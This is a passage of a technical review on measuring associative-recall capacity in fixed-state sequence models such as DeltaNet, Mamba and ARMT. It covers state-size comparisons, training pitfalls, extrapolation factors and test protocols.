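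Models with one layer and N = 12, two layers and N = 6, three layers and N = 4, or four layers and N = 3 all scored about 38% on MQAR. In these simplified models, state therefore adds up across layers, so a fair comparison has to count the state in every layer.

The arrangement of heads mattered more than in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments. Recall fell when several heads shared the same values. It improved over a single head only when each head had its own keys, queries and values, which requires more weights.

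A larger experiment used vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and lists of 250 to 1,000 pairs. Accuracy fell with vocabulary size somewhat faster than the formula predicts. On the scale where the theory gives a slope of 1, the fitted slopes ranged from 1.18 to 1.56. The logarithm therefore gives a good but inexact first estimate of the effect of vocabulary size.

### Comparing architectures at equal state size

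If capacity is close to S/32, a model with twice the state will recall about twice as many pairs even if its update rule is no better. Matching the number of weights doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't fix the size of the state. A linear-attention layer of width w with h square heads has w²/h numbers in its state. At width 64, a layer with four heads has 1,024 numbers in its state and a layer with one head has 4,096, though the two have almost the same number of weights.

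The term "state size" can also mislead, because in Mamba it often means N, the count of numbers per channel. In *Kalman Linear Attention*, Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026) describe a state with N slots in each of D channels, or N × D numbers in total. A Mamba layer with N = 16 and 2,048 channels therefore stores 32,768 numbers, not 16. Their own design also stores an estimate of how certain each number is, and a fair count would include those estimates. The circuit that Koren and colleagues analyse expands the embedding to twice its width, so it stores 2DN numbers, but only half of them hold the values it reads out.

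Rodkin and colleagues compared their Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer (ARMT) with Mamba on the Remember task. Both models had four layers, a width of 128 and about 500,000 weights, and the researchers report that their recurrent states were the same size. They trained both models on progressively longer lists, up to 200 pairs, and used accuracy to estimate how many pairs each model stored. ARMT stored more pairs than Mamba, averaged over three runs each.

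Rodkin and colleagues conclude that ARMT makes better use of its memory than Mamba. The comparison matches the size of the state, but a difference in how hard the pairs are to form could also have contributed. ARMT reads one pair per segment and can use ordinary attention within the segment to combine the three tokens of a key before it writes anything to memory, whereas Mamba has to form the same key while reading the tokens one at a time.

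Both models stored more than the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which passes a small set of memory vectors from one segment to the next. Rodkin and colleagues don't report that its state was the same size, so its lower capacity could be due to a weaker mechanism or a smaller memory. A variant that passed memory vectors in every layer did no better. This supports their view that the association matrix matters, but it isn't a substitute for comparing the models at equal state size.

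*Triadic Linear Attention* compares several ways to enlarge the state of gated DeltaNet language models while keeping the number of weights about equal. The original model scored 26.2% on average over six text tasks that require recall. Doubling the state with larger heads, more heads or longer values raised this to between 26.6% and 27.5%, and adding a second key raised it to 28.4%. Enlarging the state without a second key gained up to 1.3 points, so a comparison with the original model alone would overstate how much of the 2.2-point gain is due to the second key.

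Equal state sizes are not enough if the test is too easy. Suppose two models each have a state of 4,096 numbers, but one has lost half of them to fast forgetting. The table gives the accuracy that the simple noise calculation predicts for each model when there are 4,096 possible values. The figures are approximate, especially for short lists.

| Pairs presented | All 4,096 numbers usable | Half of them usable |
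|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 94% |
| 128 | 94% | 47% |
| 256 | 47% | 11% |

At 32 pairs the two models look equally good, though one can hold twice as much as the other. The difference between them is largest around S/32, here 128 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto saw the same pattern in training, where linear attention and DeltaNet outperformed the gated designs most clearly on the longer lists. Showing that two architectures have equal recall therefore requires testing them at loads where at least one makes many errors.

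## When a low score reflects training and not memory size

A trained model's score is only a lower bound on its architecture's capacity, because training may not find the best weights. For example, Boesch and Wee's gated DeltaNet layer first scored 51.8% on 32 pairs, although the curve from Koren and colleagues predicts roughly 90% for a state of that size and 26 possible values. The layer reached 99.9% with both a better learning rate and a short convolution.

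### Learning rate and starting weights

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights. Okpekpe and Orvieto studied its effect in more than 3,000 training runs on MQAR and copying. Their MQAR lists ranged from 4 pairs in 64 tokens to 64 pairs in 512 tokens, and they searched for the best learning rate separately for every model, width and length. Two-layer softmax attention did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena (a gated convolution) scored near zero for most learning rates but almost perfectly within a narrow range.

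Arora and colleagues had tried fewer learning rates, so they could have missed that window. Earlier researchers had concluded that a recurrent model needs a width about equal to the sequence length. With the finer search over learning rates, Mamba solved the task at widths far below the sequence length. Hyena also improved but still scored lower than softmax attention at small widths, so tuning doesn't explain every gap.

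Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that forgetting narrows the window. The repeated shrinking that weakens an old pair also shrinks the gradient, which training uses to improve how the layer stored that pair. With α = 0.9, about 0.00003 of the gradient remains after 100 tokens. DeltaNet, which has no forget gate, was the only recurrent model they found to be as stable as softmax attention.

A single learning rate for all models can therefore distort a comparison. Boesch and Wee tested the official version of Mamba-2 against their gated DeltaNet layer with a convolution, at equal state size and with five runs per setting:

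| Learning rate | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet with convolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 0.003 | 95.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 60.6% | 33.0% |

The gap is 10 points at the lowest rate and 4.5 points when both models are at their best. At the highest rate, the ranking reverses. The software also affects the score. Boesch and Wee's own version of Mamba-2, with the same state size, averaged only 59.2% at the lowest rate.

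The starting weights can also decide whether a model learns to recall. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) examined a small Mamba that had failed to learn to copy 50-character strings, and found that its layers drew only on the recent past. They changed the starting weights so that the forget factors were near 1 and the query and key vectors were aligned, which makes a layer behave much like plain linear attention at the start of training. In Mamba-2, starting with a convolution that passes its input through unchanged also helped. With the new starting weights, a small Mamba learned to copy in a few hundred steps, compared with the tens of thousands reported in earlier work.

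Removing the forgetting after training does not fix a low score. Lindqvist and Orvieto set every forget factor to exactly 1 in the trained Kimi Delta Attention layer that had lost 43.7% of its state to fast forgetting. Its copying accuracy fell from 48.5% to 0.4% because the other weights depended on the forgetting.

A model's shape also affects whether it learns. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained two Mamba models with 150 million weights each to copy strings. The model with 24 layers of width 1,024 reached 16% accuracy, while the model with 12 layers of width 1,408 reached 100%. If both keep the same number of values per channel, the 24-layer model had about 45% more state in total.

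### A short convolution that leaves the state the same size

Boesch and Wee's main experiment changes one component at a time: a convolution over four tokens, the delta rule or a forget gate. Every model has one layer, a width of 32, about 29,000 weights and 1,024 numbers in its state. The convolution adds about 500 weights and no recurrent state. It needs access to the previous three tokens, but those can't hold a list of 32 pairs.

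The table gives accuracy on 32 pairs. RWKV-7 is a recurrent design that combines forgetting with a form of the delta rule, and one row shows its accuracy without the delta-rule term.

| Layer | No convolution, shared learning rate | Convolution, shared learning rate | No convolution, best learning rate | Convolution, best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% | 87.0% | 99.9% |
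| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% | Not reported | 100% |
| RWKV-7 without delta-rule term | 39.0% | 95.8% | Not reported | 99.7% |
| Mamba-2, Boesch and Wee's version | 15.1% | 59.2% | 17.2% | Not reported |

At the shared learning rate, the convolution raises gated DeltaNet's score by 46.5 points. Tuning both versions shrinks the gain to about 13 points, so much of the original gap came from a poor learning rate for the version without a convolution. Tuning barely improves Mamba-2 without its convolution. In RWKV-7, the delta-rule term adds 26 points without a convolution, but only 3 points with one and almost nothing after tuning. Comparing a DeltaNet without a convolution to a standard Mamba, which has one, is therefore a poor test of their update rules.

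The convolution helps because it puts the key and its value into the same write. Raghavan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Take*, give the algebra. A convolution over c tokens replaces each key vector with a sum of recent ones, weighted by a_r, so the sum of the writes v_i k_i^T becomes

Σ_i Σ_r a_r v_i k_(i−r)^T, with r from 0 to c − 1

The r = 1 term links a value to the token just before it, which recall tests require. In a test with keys and values at different positions, a change that let the memory hold more pairs left recall at chance (10%). Adding a convolution over three tokens raised recall to 92%.

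A convolution isn't always necessary, though. Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without one, so its recurrence can learn to link neighbouring tokens. Okpekpe and Orvieto removed the convolution from a one-layer Mamba and still measured 98%, compared with 17.2% in Boesch and Wee's experiment. Model size may explain the difference, since Okpekpe and Orvieto tested widths up to 2,048, and all of Boesch and Wee's layers solved every list at a width of 128. The weaker training of Boesch and Wee's own Mamba-2 version may also have contributed.

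### Failing on four pairs among distractors

The same kinds of layer failed on the distractor task described earlier, which has only four pairs and one question at the end. Boesch and Wee trained two-layer models with three kinds of recurrent layer at sequence lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, with five runs for each combination. All 45 runs scored between 1.4% and 2.3%, where chance is 1.9%. A two-layer softmax model scored 100% in all 15 of its runs.

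The state has room for four pairs, so memory size isn't the cause. Gradual forgetting doesn't explain the low scores either, because it would lower scores at longer distances, and these models were already at chance on the shortest sequences. Boesch and Wee conclude that the models never learned to store the pairs and ignore the distractors. Each training sequence had only one scored answer, at the end. Until a model protects its pairs from the distractors, that answer provides almost no signal about what to write to the state.

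They tested this explanation with a distance curriculum, which varies the distance between the list and the question instead of the number of pairs. Each training batch used a random distance between zero and the maximum, while the test always used the maximum. Short distances let the model learn the lookup first. With this training, a model of the same design and size scored 100%, up from 2.1%.

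Longer sequences needed a different schedule. With 256 tokens and distractors that reused keys from the list, training with random distances failed in all nine runs, while raising the maximum distance step by step succeeded in four of five. At 512 tokens, the stepwise schedule failed in all six runs because it kept raising the distance whether or not the model had learned the current one. Boesch and Wee then raised the distance only while the model's recent accuracy stayed above 60%, and all six runs scored between 82.5% and 99.3%. The earlier failures therefore reflected the training schedule rather than a length limit in the architecture.

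### Runs that either succeed or fail

A run's seed is the number that determines its random starting weights and training data. On the distractor task, changing only the seed often made the difference between near-perfect recall and chance. The table shows ten runs for each kind of training at 64 tokens. The models read the sequence in both directions, except in the last row.

| Training | Runs above 80% | Mean accuracy |
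|---|---|---|
| Four scored answers per sequence, maximum distance only | 1 of 10 | 12% |
| Distance curriculum, one scored answer | 7 of 10 | 75% |
| Distance curriculum, four scored answers | 6 of 10 | 67% |
| Same, reading forward only | 5 of 10 | 63% |

The mean of 12% in the top row comes from nine runs at 2% and one at 100%, so it doesn't represent any of them. Similarly, a mean of 75% on four pairs would suggest that the model stores three, but five of those ten runs always or almost always recalled all four pairs, and two scored barely above chance. The success rate describes such results better because it measures how reliably the training method works.

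Averages over a few runs can also suggest effects that don't exist. In Boesch and Wee's first three runs on 32 pairs, DeltaNet averaged 76.9% and gated DeltaNet 44.6%, so it seemed that the forget gate lowered the score by 32 points. After 20 runs the averages were 56.1% and 51.8%, a difference well within chance variation.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two success rates. Take the 1 success in 10 without the curriculum and the 7 in 10 with it. If the training method made no difference, the eight successes would fall at random among the 20 runs. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

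2 × (10 × 120 + 45) / 125,970 ≈ 0.02

where 125,970 is the number of ways to choose 8 runs out of 20. The curriculum therefore very probably helped. A split of 3 against 1 would be much weaker evidence, because chance alone produces one at least that uneven 58% of the time.

One successful run shows that the state has enough room, provided that the score comes from new test sequences and passes the rebinding control. Failed runs are much weaker evidence about capacity, because training can fail even when the state is large enough. If training succeeds 10% of the time, ten runs will all fail with a probability of 35%, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The threshold for success should be set before the runs, because it affects how many count as successes. When the distractors reused the keys, one of ten forward-only runs passed a threshold of 80%, but three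 passed 60%.

### A transformer that failed with every pair in its cache

Larson's DeltaNet variant, with 14 million weights and two 64-by-64 matrices, recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly. A transformer of similar size, trained on the same sequences for the same 20,000 steps, averaged 2.8%, compared with 3.1% for chance. Its cache held every pair, so lack of memory can't explain the failure. Larson then tried 11 transformer configurations with three seeds each, using up to 44.6 million weights and 60,000 training steps. None passed the threshold of three times chance.

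The transformer never learned the task, so its low score doesn't show how much memory the task requires. For this reason, Larson rejects the conclusion that DeltaNet recalls more with 32 KiB of state than a transformer does with a much larger cache. Two-layer transformers solve similar tests in other studies, so the problem probably lies in this task or its training recipe, but Larson did not find the cause.

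Boesch and Wee found that a transformer can fail because of how it encodes position, even when every pair is available. Under the distance curriculum, a transformer that learned a separate vector for each absolute position scored about 4.6% in all five runs, because the list no longer appeared at a fixed position. With rotary positions, which make attention depend on relative distance, six of ten runs succeeded.

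Larson's failed test with 48 pairs is just as inconclusive about DeltaNet, because it was a single run of only 5,000 steps. DeltaNet's memory also appears large enough for 48 pairs. In the 32-pair model, erasing the first matrix destroyed recall and erasing the second hardly affected it, so the pairs were stored in the first matrix's 4,096 numbers. At one pair per 32 numbers, a matrix of that size should hold about 128 pairs. Finding a limit would require training for at least the full 20,000 steps, with several seeds and a range of pair counts.

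### A gate that acts before the model knows what matters

Most recall tests put the question last, so the model has to store the whole list. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) put the question first. They gave two pretrained Mamba-2 language models, with 8 billion and 7.3 billion weights, a name to look up, followed by a phone book that included it. The models only had to retain one ten-digit number, about 33 bits, and each layer's state holds more than a million values. Accuracy still fell gradually as the phone book grew, as it would if the state were filling up.

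Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books. The word helps because each Mamba layer computes a gate from the current token's vector alone, and that gate controls how strongly the layer writes the token and how much of the old state it keeps. Without the added word, the vector has to encode a link to a name that appeared hundreds of tokens earlier, and the layers build up that link gradually.

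Yarden and colleagues measured the delay by training simple classifiers to tell the right entry from the others. The classifiers could do this from the token vectors after one or two layers with the added word, but without it their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten. The gates lagged several layers further behind, so some of the layers that matter most for retrieval had already processed the digits with poorly set gates.

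Two interventions confirmed that the gates were responsible. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the ten digits from a run with the added word into a run without it, and accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word. Copying in the other direction lowered accuracy by a similar amount. When they scaled up the gates for the correct digits, accuracy was nearly perfect. The state therefore had room for the number, and the model could read it out.

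The cause could be how these models were trained or Mamba's reliance on a single token's vector to set the gate. Yarden and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A larger state might still help, because other entries take up room when the gate fails to filter them out. But the extra room would compensate for poor selection, since the task itself needs very little storage.

### The case for size as the limit

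Jelassi and colleagues make the strongest case that fixed size itself is what holds these models back. A state of B bits can take at most 2^B different values, so a model can correctly reproduce at most 2^B strings from it. There are D^L possible strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so on random strings

error ≥ 1 − 2^B / D^L

The model fails on more than half of all strings when B is below L log₂ D − 1, regardless of the training method.

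However, the experiments were far from this bound. Copying 300 random letters requires about 1,410 bits. A single Mamba layer with 32,768 numbers could hold roughly 13,000 bits at the 0.4 bits per number that trained linear-attention layers achieve. The best fixed-state model did learn to copy strings of this length, but it learned much less easily than the transformers, needing about 100 times as many training examples.

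Two of their other results fit a memory limit better. Pretrained Mamba models lost more accuracy than transformers when the words of a text were shuffled, which makes the text harder to compress. Shuffled text is also unlike anything in their training data, so this evidence is only suggestive. In a lookup task, fixed-state models did much worse on long strings when the key came after the string than when it came first and they needed to store very little. However, changing the order also changes the procedure the model has to learn, and the strings had at most about 100 tokens.

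The key-first result also bears on the question that Yarden and colleagues leave open. Fixed-state models trained directly on that task solved it perfectly, while the pretrained Mamba models did poorly on a similar phone-book task. This suggests that training is at least part of the cause, although a phone book is much longer than the strings in the key-first task.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found that recall grew with state size, which is the best evidence for a size limit. Their gated designs learned more slowly than linear attention and DeltaNet but approached about the same number of pairs. Size therefore limits recall when the load is near one pair per 32 numbers in the state. A failure at a small fraction of that load needs another explanation.

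### A diagnostic procedure

A low score has several possible causes, and the cheapest checks should come first.

1. Check that the two-layer softmax reference model passes.
2. Estimate what should fit. For thousands of possible values, S/32 pairs is a reasonable starting point. A 64-by-64 matrix should recall nearly all of 64 pairs, so a score of 20% at that load is suspicious.
3. Search the learning rate for each model separately, in steps of about a factor of three or finer. If the best rate is at the edge of the range, extend the range.
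4. Run at least ten seeds at the best rate and plot each one.
5. Double the training time. If the recalled count is still rising, it isn't yet a limit.
6. Vary the load without filler, then vary the distance with a fixed number of pairs.
7. Change the state size while keeping the width and training the same. In a linear-attention layer, using fewer heads does this.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | What to do next |
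|---|---|---|
| The recalled count levels off near S/32 as the load rises | The state is full | Quadruple the state; the count should rise about fourfold |
| Recall fails at loads far below S/32 | Training failed, or the model doesn't form the pairs | Start with fewer pairs, train longer, add a convolution |
| Accuracy falls steadily with distance at a fixed load | The model forgets, or the filler interferes | Inspect the forget factors; compare repeated filler with varied filler |
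| Accuracy is at chance even at short distances | The model never learned to protect the pairs from the filler | Use a distance curriculum that advances only when accuracy is high |
| Some seeds succeed and others fail | The state has room, but training is unreliable | Report the success rate and change the training method |
| The score depends strongly on the learning rate | The optimiser is the bottleneck | Search more finely and retune every model in the comparison |
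| A larger state makes no difference | Something other than storage limits recall | Test selection by marking the relevant pair |

No single row is conclusive. The phone-book scores fell gradually with load even though the model had to keep only one number, so a smooth decline doesn't prove that the state is full. Better recall with a larger state is also ambiguous, because larger models are often easier to train. If the number of pairs recalled grows in proportion to state size, that is much harder to explain by training alone, especially if several designs approach the same count and neither more training nor a better learning rate raises it.

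## Testing with more pairs than the model was trained on

A model that recalls 64 pairs after training on lists of 64 may have learned a general way to store and look up pairs, or one that works only at that length. Many recall scores can't separate the two, because researchers such as Okpekpe and Orvieto train and test each model at the same size. An extrapolation test uses longer lists than any in training. The generalisation factor summarises the result:

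G = n_pass / n_train

n_train is the largest number of pairs in any training sequence, and n_pass is the largest number at which test accuracy meets a stated criterion, such as 90%. The ratio n_pass / n_train is 4 for a model that is trained on up to 16 pairs and meets the criterion at up to 64.

"Generalisation" also has a weaker meaning in this literature. Dennis and colleagues use it for correct answers on new random pairs. Any recall test with fresh pairs requires this, and a model can do it with a factor of 1.

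### How the criterion changes the factor

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) reports an early test of this kind. The network reads from and writes to a separate memory of 128 locations, each holding 20 numbers. It was shown a list of items, then one item from the list, and had to output the item that followed it in the list. Each item was three random six-bit vectors, so the answer had 18 bits. Training used lists of 2 to 6 items. The best version of the network was nearly perfect on lists of up to 12 items, twice the longest training list. At 15 items its average error was still below 1 bit per sequence, so a looser criterion raises the factor to 2.5.

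An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, did much worse on the longer lists. But its loss was still above zero after training on a million lists, so its scores on longer lists are weak evidence about extrapolation.

*Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes a later network with a far larger memory. It was trained on associative recall with sequences of up to 10,000 steps, then tested on sequences of 200,000. The criterion was only that the network did much better than chance, so the result doesn't show that it could store 20 times as many pairs. A model that stored no more pairs than it had in training could still recall one pair in 20 from a list 20 times as long, which is well above chance when the answer has 48 random bits.

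The same reasoning applies to any accuracy criterion. If a model can store only n_train pairs, its accuracy on a longer list of n pairs is about n_train/n. It can therefore meet a 50% criterion on lists with twice as many pairs as in training, without storing any additional pairs. Under a 90% criterion, the same model reaches only about 1.1 times the training number.

### Three quantities that can grow

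A longer test sequence may contain more pairs to hold at once, more writes to keys already in memory, or more filler between a pair and its question. A model can handle one of these increases and fail at another, so an experiment needs to vary each one separately.

Graves and colleagues saw such a split in a copying task, in which the network had to output a sequence a given number of times. In training, both the length and the number of repeats ranged from one to ten. When the researchers doubled the length, the network copied almost perfectly. When they doubled the number of repeats, it still copied fairly accurately but lost count and didn't stop at the right point. Raghavan and colleagues likewise use separate experiments to measure how many associations a memory retains and how long one association survives.

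The largest published extrapolation factors are for distance rather than number of pairs. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, trained a two-layer model on sequences of 256 tokens in which it had to recall what had followed an earlier token. It remained accurate up to 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length, while no other method went beyond twice the training length. The vocabulary had only 16 tokens, so the model never had to hold more than 16 associations. The result shows that Mamba can preserve a very small memory across a million tokens, but not that it can hold more pairs than it saw in training. *Motif-Mamba* (2026) repeats the test with the same training length and vocabulary, on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.

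Rodkin and colleagues report that their Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer (ARMT) can handle inputs 60 times as long as those it was trained on. They trained it on up to 16,000 tokens and tested it on BABILong, a benchmark that hides a few relevant facts in long stretches of other text. At 1 million tokens, the length behind the factor of 60, ARMT correctly answered 98.5% of questions that need one fact and 72.1% of those that need three. If we require at least 90% accuracy, the factor for three-fact questions is only 4, because accuracy is 90.4% at 64,000 tokens and 86.0% at 128,000.

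On the one-fact questions, accuracy was 89.4% at the next length tested, 10 million tokens, so lowering the criterion from 90% to 89% would raise the factor from about 60 to about 600. The paper gives Mamba a factor of 8, but only because technical limits ended most of its tests at 128,000 tokens. On the one-fact questions, Mamba still scored 92.3% at 500,000 tokens, a factor of about 31.

### The factor of 10 in the Rewrite task

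Rodkin and colleagues also report a generalisation factor of 10 for ARMT on the Rewrite task, in which keys repeat and the correct answer is the latest value for that key. They trained it on up to 50 pairs, and it remained accurate on 500. Mamba and the Recurrent Memory Transformer became slightly less accurate once the lists exceeded the training length.

Rewrite has only 16 possible keys, so longer lists add almost nothing to store. If every key is equally likely, a list of 50 pairs contains on average

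16 × (1 − (15/16)^50) = 15.4

different keys, and a list of 500 contains practically all 16, an increase by a factor of only 1.04. The number of writes per key does grow tenfold, from about 3 to about 31.

The result is evidence of stable overwriting, which is an achievement. Plain linear attention would give the latest value no more weight than each of about 30 older ones. ARMT struggled with hundreds of updates when Rodkin and colleagues removed a correction to how it normalises its reads. But the factor of 10 doesn't come from their Remember task, in which each extra pair takes more storage.

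*Memory by Design* (Dowling, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also varies the number of writes while keeping the number of pairs fixed. Its Bayesian Layer has a fixed-size state and keeps a second matrix alongside its memory. This matrix records how much evidence the layer has received about each direction in key space, and the layer uses it to protect well-established pairs from later writes.

In one experiment, the model stores eight target pairs and eight distractor pairs, with each distractor's key resembling one target's key. The sequence then repeats the distractor writes up to 8 times in training and up to 64 times in the test. After 64 repeats, the Bayesian Layer recalled 65.0% of the targets, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Recall fell almost to zero in networks with the delta rule, linear attention or gated linear attention.

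That test increases the number of writes eightfold and also makes the keys much harder to tell apart. The overlap between a target's key and its distractor's key was 0.60 to 0.80 in training and 0.98 in the test, so the score reflects both changes.

### From 64 pairs to 256

Dowling and colleagues also tested whether models could hold more pairs than they saw in training. They trained two-layer models on MQAR with 4 to 64 pairs in sequences of up to 256 tokens, then tested them on 128 pairs in 512 tokens and 256 pairs in 1,024 tokens. All the designs used the same training data, so we can compare how well they extrapolate. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs for some of the designs.

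| Model | Width | 64 pairs (trained) | 128 pairs | 256 pairs | Factor at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Layer | 256 | 100% | 100% | 94.4% | At least 4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 256 | 100% | 99.9% | 86.6% | 2 |
| Mamba-2 | 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 84.3% | 2 |
| Softmax attention | 256 | 100% | 98.5% | 59.1% | 2 |
| Mamba-2 | 128 | 99.3% | 90.4% | 45.6% | 2 |
| Softmax attention | 128 | 100% | 98.1% | 50.4% | 2 |
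| Mamba-2 | 64 | 76.1% | 34.7% | 9.8% | Below 1 |

The Bayesian Layer's factor could be higher than 4, since the test ended at 256 pairs. Its advantage over gated DeltaNet is harder to interpret, because it has a second matrix as large as the first and so carries forward twice as many numbers. The ranking also depends on the criterion. At 80%, gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 of width 256 would also reach a factor of 4, and at 99%, softmax attention would drop to 1.

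Averages also hide differences between runs. For Mamba-2 at width 256, the three runs' scores on 256 pairs had a mean of 84.3% and a standard deviation of 12.1 points. With that mean and spread, at least one run must have scored above 91% and at least one below 78%. At a 90% criterion, at least one run therefore had a factor of 4 and at least one had a factor of 2.

A failure to extrapolate can look like a full memory. At width 128, softmax attention recalled about 126 pairs from lists of 128 and about 129 from lists of 256. This plateau would normally suggest that the model had run out of room, but its cache held all 256 pairs. Mamba-2 of the same width had a similar plateau, at about 116 and 117 pairs, but a plateau beyond the training size is not enough to show that a fixed state is full.

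### From 8 pairs to 4,096

Brösamle reports a far larger factor for the number of pairs held at once. His method, latest exact match attention, turns each key into a 64-bit code and stores the value in a dictionary under that code. A query returns the most recent value with exactly the same code. The dictionary gains an entry for each new code, so the state grows with the number of different keys.

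Small two-layer models trained only on lists of 8 pairs scored between 99.58% and 99.73% on lists of 4,096 across three runs. The models had to hold all 4,096 pairs at once, 512 times as many as in training. The factor may be higher, because a list of 4,096 already uses the whole key vocabulary. The stored codes support this reading, since each model used about 4,100 different codes across two such lists, close to one per key.

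The sequence also grew from 25 tokens to 12,289, and the average distance between a pair and its question grew about 512-fold. A model that passes has handled all these changes together, but if the models had failed, the test could not have shown which change was responsible.

The paper's main figure also plots softmax attention and gated DeltaNet, but it doesn't compare their extrapolation with that of Brösamle's mechanism. He trained both on a curriculum that repeatedly doubled the number of pairs, from 2 to 4,096, and took the score at each size from the model trained at that size. Gated DeltaNet's decline on long lists is therefore evidence about how many pairs it could learn to store, and softmax attention's high scores are not evidence that it extrapolates. Brösamle used the curriculum because softmax attention failed to learn the task when training started on longer lists. It had not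 learned lists of even 4 pairs after 100,000 steps.

An appendix includes a comparison model trained only on 8 pairs. It uses stick-breaking attention, in which a strong match with a recent key reduces the weight on earlier keys. Like softmax attention, it keeps every key and value.

| Pairs | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6% | 98% | 94% |
| 4,096 | 0% | 23% | 9% |

With a 90% criterion, two of the runs have a factor of at least 64 and the third has a lower one. All three failed at 4,096 even though every pair was available. Brösamle traces these failures to small weights on the wrong pairs.

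The exact-match models' accuracy also depended on the learning-rate schedule. When Brösamle lowered the learning rate gradually to zero instead of dropping it partway through, the three runs scored 97.34%, 0.05% and 99.33% on 4,096 pairs.

The next table shows what grew between training and test in the main results so far.

| Result | Factor | Held at once | Writes per key | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
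| Gu and Dao, recall over distance | 4,096 | At most 16 associations | Not varied separately | 256 to 1,048,576 tokens |
| Rodkin and colleagues, BABILong | 60 | 1 to 3 facts per question | Not varied separately | 16,000 to 1 million tokens |
| Rodkin and colleagues, Rewrite | 10 | 15.4 to 16 values | 3 to 31 | 51 to 501 segments |
| Dowling and colleagues, MQAR | At least 4 | 64 to 256 pairs | 1 | 256 to 1,024 tokens |
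| Brösamle, exact match | At least 512 | 8 to 4,096 pairs | 1 | 25 to 12,289 tokens |

### The ceiling for a fixed state

A fixed state limits the factor however well the model has learned the task. Suppose C is the largest number of pairs at which the architecture could meet the criterion with any weights. The weights that a model learns from short lists are one of those possibilities, so n_pass can't exceed C, and

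G ≤ C / n_train

A state of 4,096 numbers should hold about 128 pairs. A model with this state can extrapolate by a factor of at most 16 if it trains on lists of 8 pairs, and at most 2 if it trains on lists of 64. If both models reached these limits, each would recall about 128 pairs, and their factors would differ only because of the length of their training lists. A researcher could therefore make the same architecture look eight times better at extrapolation by training it on shorter lists.

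The ceiling also makes comparisons between fixed and growing states unfair. A fixed-state model trained on 8 pairs would have to hold 4,096 pairs to match the factor of 512. At one pair per 32 numbers, that requires a state of 131,072 numbers, 32 times as large as the one in this example.

A larger state raises the limit on how far recall can extend beyond the number of pairs seen in training. In the experiments by Dowling and colleagues, Mamba-2 models with widths of 64, 128 and 256 had states of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 numbers per layer. At 32 numbers per pair, a single layer could hold roughly 64, 256 and 1,024 pairs, or about 1, 4 and 16 times the 64 pairs used in training. The smallest model had almost no room for additional pairs, so its low score on 128 pairs is not evidence that its procedure fails on longer lists. The two larger models probably had room for more pairs than they recalled.

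A measured capacity is only a lower bound, so a model trained on short lists could exceed it, and the estimate would then need correcting. This is most likely when training directly on long lists is difficult, as it was for softmax attention in Brösamle's experiments. The capacity and the factor must also use the same criterion.

### A protocol for the test

The following protocol suits a fixed-state model with 4,096 numbers, using the test layout specified earlier.

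Each training sequence contains 1 to 16 pairs, with the number drawn afresh each time. If the model's capacity is about 128 pairs, recall can be tested at up to 8 times the training maximum before reaching that limit. Varying the number discourages the model from learning a procedure that relies on one fixed length. Rodkin and colleagues vary the number of pairs in Remember for this reason, although Brösamle found that training at a single size can be enough. If a curriculum includes longer lists at any stage, n_train is the number of pairs in the longest one.

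Training a second group of models directly at each test load, with a curriculum if necessary, shows how many pairs the state can hold. Failures by the models trained on short lists can't show this, because those models may fail on longer lists even when the state has enough capacity.

The short lists used in training need to cover the full vocabulary of keys and values, or the longer lists will contain tokens that the model never learned to represent. The keys also need to appear in many combinations, because a long list may combine keys that rarely appeared together in training. Brösamle's models saw about 205 million lists of 8, so any two of the 4,096 keys appeared together about 680 times. In the training set used by Dowling and colleagues, which has 180,000 lists, any two keys appear together in only about six lists.

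**Position range.** A list of 16 pairs takes 49 tokens in this layout and a list of 128 takes 385, so the longer test also uses positions that never occurred in training. Testing the model on 16 pairs plus 336 filler tokens checks the effect of length. Another option is to include filler in training, so that the training sequences are as long as those in the test. This changes the training distribution, so the results should be reported separately.

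The main test should write each key only once. A separate test can measure overwriting by fixing the number of keys at 16 and increasing the number of writes per key. Its training examples should show whether the first or the latest value is correct.

A suitable test grid is 16, 24, 32, 48, 64, 96, 128, 192 and 256 pairs. If each load were double the previous one, the factor could only be 1, 2, 4 and so on, and a small change in accuracy could double it. If the model still passes at the largest load, the factor is a lower bound.

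Researchers should run at least ten seeds, count the runs that meet the criterion on 16 pairs, and then calculate a factor for each of those runs. They should choose checkpoints only by accuracy at the trained loads, because choosing them by scores on longer lists would inflate the factor.

*Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) shows why the first count matters. It compares versions of a design whose state grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. After training at 128 tokens, the original version scored 3.3% at 256 tokens and a modified version scored 33.2%. But even at 128 tokens, runs of the original version scored either near-perfect or near chance. Without each run's scores at both lengths, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from better extrapolation and how much from more reliable training.

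At each test load, the two groups of models and the padded list together narrow down the explanation:

| Trained at this load | Trained on up to 16 pairs | 16 pairs, padded to this length | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Recall carries over to this load |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The state has room, but the learned procedure fails with more pairs |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Length or filler may be responsible |
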